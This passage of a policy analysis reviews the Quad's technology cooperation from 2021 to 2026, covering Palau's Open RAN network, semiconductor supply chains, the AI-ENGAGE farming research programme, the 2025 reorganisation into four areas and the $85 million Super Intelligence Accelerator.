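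Palau's small size makes the project hard to copy without aid. Simon Fraser, PNCC's chief executive, told Ngirairikl in *Connecting the Pacific* that the company has the same costs as operators in Guam or Texas but "a fraction of the customers". Grants do not cover all the costs, and Palauan law bars competitors because the market is so small. PNCC has designed the network so that operators in other Pacific countries can share it, which could spread the cost if they join.

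### Supply chains and semiconductors

The supply-chain work mainly produced agreed texts. The Quad's *Common Statement of Principles on Critical Technology Supply Chains*, which the leaders launched in Tokyo, covers security, transparency, autonomy and integrity. Under the statement, suppliers should build security into their products and be open about how they do it, and customers should avoid suppliers that hide weaknesses. Governments and companies should check that suppliers are free of foreign influence that could limit their ability to make their own decisions.

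In 2021, Trisha Ray had criticised the Quad's talk of "trusted" technology as vague. The passage on autonomy clarified it somewhat by making a supplier's independence one test of trust. But many suppliers are under some foreign influence, and the leaders did not say how much was too much. They also recognised each country's right to choose its own suppliers. Two Quad members could therefore apply these voluntary principles to the same company and reach different decisions.

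At the same summit the White House reported that the four countries had mapped their capacity and vulnerabilities in semiconductor supply chains. They had promised this study in September 2021, but they do not seem to have published it. Without it, outsiders cannot tell which weaknesses the governments found or whether their later policies addressed them. The White House's summary of the Hiroshima summit does not mention semiconductors.

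In Wilmington the leaders welcomed the completion of a memorandum for a Semiconductor Supply Chains Contingency Network. Such a network could help governments warn one another of shortages and coordinate their response. The leaders described its purpose only as cooperation on supply chain risks and announced no budget, stockpile or emergency procedure. Josh Rubin, a White House official, expected the Quad's commerce and industry ministers to discuss semiconductors at their first meeting, according to LatestLY's *Semiconductors on agenda of 1st Quad Commerce and Industry Ministers meeting*.

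Australia offered A$50 million for projects on clean-energy supply chains, covering solar panels, batteries and equipment that makes hydrogen, under a programme that the leaders announced in Hiroshima as part of their climate work. A member could therefore pay for supply-chain work despite the Quad's informality, but no government made a similar offer for chips in the three summit summaries.

### Private investment, quantum technology and biotechnology

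The leaders relied partly on private investors to support new technologies. The Quad Investors Network (QUIN) is a non-profit group of investors and executives that tries to arrange funding and partnerships across the four countries. The White House announced QUIN's launch at the Tokyo summit and again at the Hiroshima summit. Between the two summits, in December 2022, the Quad held a technology investment forum in Sydney with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. ExecutiveGov (2023), an American trade publication, reported that QUIN had an advisory board and five expert groups, on AI, clean energy and critical minerals, mobile networks, semiconductors, and quantum information.

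The Wilmington summary credits QUIN with supporting ten major investments and partnerships that year in critical minerals, renewable energy, cyber security and aerospace. Apparently none were in semiconductors or quantum technology, although the leaders praised QUIN's work in both fields in a statement quoted by the Quad Investors Network (2024). The summary does not name the companies or give the sums involved, so it is impossible to judge how many deals would have happened without QUIN. The network was also helping to set up a start-up campus and a business accelerator in Tokyo.

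QUIN, a private body, extended the Quad's interest in future technologies beyond biotechnology to quantum technology. This field uses the behaviour of very small things, such as single atoms and particles of light, for computing, measurement and secure communication. In 2024 QUIN's Quantum Center of Excellence produced a report on how the four countries could combine their money and expertise in the field. The leaders did not commit public money to carry out the report's advice.

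By 2023 the governments were exploring cooperation on synthetic biology through official talks and Track 1.5 dialogues, although they do not seem to have published the scan of biotechnology promised in 2021. In Wilmington they announced BioExplore, a plan to use AI to study living things in ecosystems across the four countries. Researchers would look for natural abilities that could lead to new medicines, hardier crops or clean energy. The initial budget of $2 million was small for such a broad aim, and the project had not yet launched. The leaders also promised principles on safe and secure research partnerships, but had not yet finished them.

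### AI-ENGAGE

The farming research programme progressed further than BioExplore. The leaders announced Advancing Innovations for Empowering NextGen Agriculture (AI-ENGAGE) in Hiroshima, when the four science agencies were still looking for ways to fund research together. The agencies signed a memorandum shortly before the Wilmington summit, where the leaders announced at least $7.5 million for joint projects. The US National Science Foundation's *AI-ENGAGE encourages collaboration on emerging technologies and agriculture* describes the programme as the first collaboration of its kind in basic research under the Quad.

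Each agency pays the researchers from its own country instead of contributing to a common fund, and the teams apply together. The Japanese rules, published by the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), required each project to include researchers from at least three of the four countries. Governments therefore don't have to send money to foreign laboratories, but several agencies have to agree on each project. JST planned to choose five to seven projects in May 2025. The agencies announced six in February 2026, nine months late.

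NSF contributed $2.4 million, and The Free Press Journal's *Quad Nations Launch $6 Million AI Initiative To Modernise Agriculture* (2026) put the combined funding at over $6 million. The joint total appears to be less than the leaders had promised in Wilmington. Exchange rates or unspent funds might explain the difference, but the published totals do not show which.

*AI projects for future ready agriculture under Quad initiative* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes projects that aim to help farmers manage crops and pests in a changing climate. Shalashnik (2026), in *CSIRO joins Quad AI projects to advance future-ready agriculture*, gives the examples of early detection of disease in orchards and smartphone apps that identify pests. When the foreign ministers reported the awards in May 2026, three years after the programme's launch, they still described these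 tools as future results.

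## Reorganisation and new technology initiatives, 2025 and 2026

On 1 July 2025, the Quad's foreign ministers cut the Quad's agenda to four areas, including critical and emerging technology. They did not explain what would happen to the 2021 working group. The leaders did not meet again until 17 November 2026, so the foreign ministers announced most of the new technology work in between. Their largest promise was more than $85 million to widen access to "trusted" AI in the Indo-Pacific.

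### From many working groups to four areas

After 2021 the Quad quickly added working groups on subjects as varied as space and counter-terrorism. In *The Quad Joint Statement*, a brief for the think tank ORF America, Lindsey Ford (2025) thought the four governments were finding these groups increasingly hard to manage. The foreign ministers met in Washington on 1 July 2025 and announced a "new, ambitious, and strong agenda" in the Quad's joint statement (2025). It covers four areas: security at sea and across borders, economic security and prosperity, critical and emerging technology, and humanitarian aid and emergency response.

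Health, climate and technology each had a working group in March 2021, but only technology kept its own heading. The ministers put health under emergency response. The Indian news site The Wire pointed out that climate had already disappeared from their statements in January 2025, just after Donald Trump returned to office.

The technology heading still covered many fields. In the Quad's fact sheet (2025) for the July meeting, the ministers promised to expand their work on AI, semiconductors, technical standards, biotechnology and cyber security. But most of the items they listed continued existing projects, such as Palau's Open RAN network and AI-ENGAGE, and none was a new project on standards or semiconductors. The ministers also opened the Quad Fellowship to graduate students based in Japan, and India started a scholarship scheme for 50 engineering students from the region.

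Some of the supply-chain work moved to the Quad's economic prosperity heading. In 2021 Jake Sullivan had said that the technology group would look at rare earths. In July 2025 the ministers launched a separate Quad Critical Minerals Initiative, and in May 2026 they agreed a framework for it to mobilise up to $20 billion in public and private support. Nagaraj Naidu, an Indian diplomat, told reporters that the figure reflected what each country was already doing, which means much of the money may not be new. India's Ministry of Mines was to lead the next working-level meeting on the framework, according to The Wire.

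### What happened to the working group

No public source shows whether the 2021 working group still meets under its name, has merged into the new technology area or has been replaced. The ministers did not mention it in the July 2025 texts or in the statement and fact sheet they issued in New Delhi in May 2026. They did not announce its closure either. Ford wrote that the ministers had pared down the "sprawling array of working groups" to four priorities, but did not say which groups had stopped meeting.

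A briefing from India's Ministry of External Affairs, updated in July 2026, shows that at least one working group continued after the reorganisation. It lists a joint statement, dated December 2025, from the third meeting of the Quad Counterterrorism Working Group, but no meeting of the technology group in 2025 or 2026. This is only weak evidence that the technology group has closed, because the ministry also listed none of its meetings in earlier years, when the group was active and produced a long report on Open RAN security.

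Officials still coordinate technology work. The ministry describes regular dialogues and workshops, and exchanges among "sherpas" (the officials who prepare leaders' summits), their deputies, senior officials and specialists. In September 2026 the sherpas met in New Delhi and discussed all four areas, including technology, according to DFAT (2026). The day-to-day work may therefore have changed less than the labels, but outsiders cannot check this without knowing who does the work.

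### Why the leaders did not meet

The Wilmington summit took place in September 2024, and almost 26 months passed before the next one. India had taken over as chair in 2024 and was due to host. In July 2025 the foreign ministers still expected a summit in India "later this year", but it never took place.

Most accounts attribute the delay to strained relations between India and the United States. The Associated Press (2026) cited disagreements over tariffs among the strains. The Star's *Quad foreign ministers fight for relevance in New Delhi* (2026) reported that Trump had declined to travel to India without a trade deal. Dhruva Jaishankar's *Five Takeaways from the Quad Joint Statement*, for ORF America, also pointed to Trump's dealings with Pakistan's military leadership. Washington was also at odds with Japan and Australia over defence spending and nuclear submarine technology.

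The governments were less direct about the delay. In May 2026 Penny Wong, Australia's foreign minister, said that a summit depended on the leaders' availability and mentioned Trump's involvement in the Middle East. The Iran war had begun in February 2026, so it could explain a delay that year but not the missed summit of 2025.

In the meantime, the foreign ministers met twice in Washington in 2025 and three times elsewhere in 2026. They had planned the first 2026 meeting for Australia but moved it to New Delhi. Brahma Chellaney, an Indian analyst quoted by The Star, warned that without a leaders' summit the Quad "risks losing its strategic coherence and punch". The ministers could still announce projects and funding, but their 2026 meetings lasted only 40 to 60 minutes, so officials must have settled most of the details beforehand.

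| Meeting | New technology items |
|---|---|
| Foreign ministers, Washington, 1 July 2025 | Technology becomes one of four areas |
| Foreign ministers, New Delhi, 26 May 2026 | 6G standards project; guide to digital identity standards |
| Foreign ministers, Manila, 22 July 2026 | None |
| Foreign ministers, Atlanta, 31 October 2026 | Super Intelligence Accelerator; search for supply-chain chokepoints; priority countries for telecoms |
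| Leaders, Manila, 17 November 2026 | None; the leaders affirm the Accelerator |

### New Delhi: 6G and digital identity

In New Delhi the ministers returned to standards, which the working group's founding clause had listed first. They planned a project on next-generation communications that would cover Open RAN but focus mainly on 6G. Engineers are still developing the 6G standards, so the four countries have a better chance of influencing them than finished ones. The ministers did not name a proposal they would support or a standards body they would approach.

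They also agreed to hold a workshop on digital identity, the electronic means by which people prove who they are. Countries use different standards, so a company that accepts one country's digital credentials may not know what checks another country makes before issuing its own, or whether the company's software can read them. The workshop would produce what the Australian Foreign Minister calls a technical "translation guide", so that governments and companies can recognise how each country applies its standards. Such a guide is easier to agree on than a common standard because it does not change national rules. It also does not oblige anyone to accept a foreign credential.

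The ministers also planned a Track 1.5 dialogue on training people for standards work. They narrowed their focus on biotechnology from the broad monitoring of 2021, and promised to work with "trusted stakeholders" on biomanufacturing to secure supplies of important medicines.

The ministers also welcomed Pax Silica as "a pillar of our shared economic security agenda" in the Quad's New Delhi joint statement (2026). Pax Silica is a US-led initiative on semiconductor, AI and mineral supply chains that began in December 2025, and all four Quad countries belong to it. The ministers supported deeper partnership on everything AI depends on, from minerals and chips to computing power and networks, but announced no Quad project on chips.

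The ministers' next meeting, in Manila on 22 July, was mainly about the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The Quad's press release on ASEAN (2026) lists technology among the shared priorities but contains no technology outcome. The ministers also hoped to build momentum for an early leaders' summit, according to Jiji Press' *Quad Foreign Ministers Agree to Deepen Cooperation with ASEAN* (2026).

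### Atlanta: the Super Intelligence Accelerator

The ministers made their largest technology announcements in Atlanta on 31 October 2026, when they met during a gathering of G20 foreign ministers. Targeted News Service lists the official text, the "Quad Joint Press Release on Economic Prosperity and Security", as a US State Department release of that date. Japan's foreign ministry also published it, with a provisional Japanese translation, according to 日本時事新聞's news report *日米豪印外相、アトランタで今年3回目の会合 AI支援に8500万ドル超の意向* (2026).

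The ministers said they intended to provide more than $85 million in technical and financial assistance for access to trusted technology, including through a new Quad SI ("Super Intelligence") Accelerator. A footnote explains that the term means artificial intelligence in Australia, India and Japan, which let the United States use its preferred term without the other three having to adopt it. The Accelerator is meant to spread the use of AI, and none of its published descriptions mentions building superintelligence in the sense researchers normally use, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people.

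The $85 million is over four times what the Quad had committed to Palau's network by September 2024. But *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans* (Jha, 2026) reported that the ministers did not say how much each country would contribute or how they would distribute the money. It is also unclear how much would go through the Accelerator, how much would be loans and whether any of it came from existing programmes. The last question matters because the $20 billion minerals figure had included existing national efforts.

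The ministers also promised to look for chokepoints (stages that depend on very few suppliers) in the supply of advanced semiconductors and AI hardware before they cause disruption. The Quad had finished a very similar mapping of semiconductors by 2022. A new search could be worthwhile because demand for AI hardware has grown enormously since then, but it is unclear whether officials will build on the earlier map or start again.

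In telecoms, the four governments would choose priority countries for cooperation on 5G, 6G, Open RAN and radio networks that use AI, and would prepare a series of "trusted" 5G projects. They did not name the countries. Choosing them in advance could help the Quad avoid spreading small grants across the region, and would give suppliers some idea of where to expect contracts. The ministers also noted that the four countries' export credit agencies, which support sales abroad with loans or guarantees, would meet in Tokyo on 18 November. The agencies could help pay for networks too expensive for grants, although the ministers did not link the meeting to the telecoms plans.

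Another $10 million, all from the United States, would support facilities in India and ASEAN countries that recover critical minerals from discarded electronics. The ministers identified the donor, purpose and recipients of this money, which they did not do for the $85 million.

### The Manila summit

Trump, Anthony Albanese of Australia, Narendra Modi of India and Sanae Takaichi of Japan met in Manila on 17 November 2026. In the Quad's summit press release (2026), they affirmed the importance of the Accelerator and said it would coordinate and fund work on AI access, deployment and technical assistance. They did not repeat the $85 million figure or give a budget, start date or list of recipients.

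According to *Trump pushes AI with Quad leaders amid China rivalry* (2026), Trump said that the group was launching the Accelerator and spending more than $85 million. In Atlanta, the ministers had said only that they intended to provide this money. It is unclear from the leaders' joint text whether the four governments have since approved it.

The leaders did not mention the working group, standards, Open RAN or semiconductors. Their text has only six bullet points, so these omissions do not prove that the work has stopped, but they indicate what the leaders wanted people to notice. Apart from the Accelerator, the nearest things to technology projects were closer cooperation on cyber security and more work on undersea cables, including electricity cables. The leaders also announced a business forum for early 2027, which would bring companies and officials together to promote commercial deals.

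### "Democratic values" and "trusted" technology

In their January 2025 statement, the Quad foreign ministers supported a region that upholds "the rule of law, democratic values, sovereignty, and territorial integrity". In July they used almost the same list but left out "democratic values". They still called their countries "our four democracies" near the end of the July statement, so Ford's claim that they had avoided any reference to democracy or human rights is slightly too strong. In New Delhi they used a similar phrase, "four leading democracies". At the Manila summit the leaders mentioned neither democracy nor human rights.

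Ford thought these omissions could weaken the Quad's influence, since its identity as a group of democracies set it apart at a time when China was presenting itself as the protector of the global order. But some governments in Southeast Asia may find the Quad easier to work with if it says less about democracy. The ministers did not explain the change.

The change affects what "trusted" technology means. The 2021 principles covered privacy, free expression and "authoritarian surveillance" as well as secure suppliers, and in 2022 the leaders added independence from foreign influence as a test. The New Delhi and Manila texts describe networks, business partners and AI as "trusted" without defining the word. The surrounding passages are about supply chains, export restrictions and dependence on a single country, so "trusted" now seems to refer mainly to who supplies a technology and whether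 that supply is safe from coercion.

By this standard, an AI system could count as trusted because of who made it, even if a government used it to monitor critics. The 2021 principles would still be an argument against such a use, but the leaders neither withdrew nor mentioned them in Manila. Trump did say that AI should be "dominated by nations that share our values and our common interests". Trusted suppliers can come from outside the Quad, since the ministers used the phrase for the companies chosen in Palau, where Finland's Nokia is building the radio network.

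The four governments still avoided naming China. Shalal (2026) reported in *Indo-Pacific Quad ministers work on supply chains, denounce arbitrary export restrictions* that in Atlanta they expressed "grave concerns" about economic coercion and arbitrary export restrictions. Japan was at the time sharply criticising Beijing over its limits on mineral exports. China's response had changed little since 2021. After the New Delhi meeting, its foreign ministry again objected to "exclusive groupings".

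### Pax Silica and the case for a narrower Quad

In May 2026, Dhruva Jaishankar called technology the "comparatively underwhelming" part of the Quad's agenda. The four countries have different priorities. The United States sees technology as an international competition and favours radical deregulation, while India concentrates on putting technology to use. Japan wants to build on its industrial strengths, and Australia on a few specialities such as quantum technology. They often prefer to work in pairs, as India and Australia do. Jaishankar also thought Pax Silica appeared to have "subsumed" the Quad's technology cooperation.

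Judging by the later meetings, "subsumed" seems about right for semiconductors but too strong for the Quad's other technology work. The search for chokepoints covers the same ground as Pax Silica, which is better placed to deal with an industry spread across many countries because it also has members outside the Quad. The ministers praised Pax Silica again in Atlanta. But Jaishankar wrote before they announced the Accelerator and the $85 million, which give the Quad a more distinct role in helping other countries in the region adopt AI. The telecoms and digital identity projects do not obviously duplicate Pax Silica either.

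Others saw the smaller agenda as an advantage. Ford expected the four areas to help the governments build momentum behind a few important projects. In a Stimson Center (2026) discussion of the New Delhi meeting, Akriti Vasudeva Kalyankar agreed that the Quad was becoming more limited, but thought this might help it deliver "tangible benefits", which it had always struggled to do. Despite the criticism of the technology work, Jaishankar also found that the Quad was working more intensively on a narrower set of issues, including critical minerals, maritime security and undersea cables.

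This argument is less convincing for technology than for maritime security, where the four countries have planned a joint exercise with patrol aircraft for 2027. The ministers reduced the number of headings, but the technology heading still covered five large fields. They then added 6G, digital identity and AI assistance without reporting the status of the 2024 semiconductor network or the BioExplore project.

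In its assessment from Australia's point of view, the Stimson discussion described the Quad as having "consistently been better at announcing initiatives than delivering results". It attributed this to differences in national interests that predated Trump, especially India's wish to keep its strategic independence. It recommended that Australia, as the next host, insist on a review of earlier commitments before the Quad announces new ones. The leaders did not include such a review in their Manila text.
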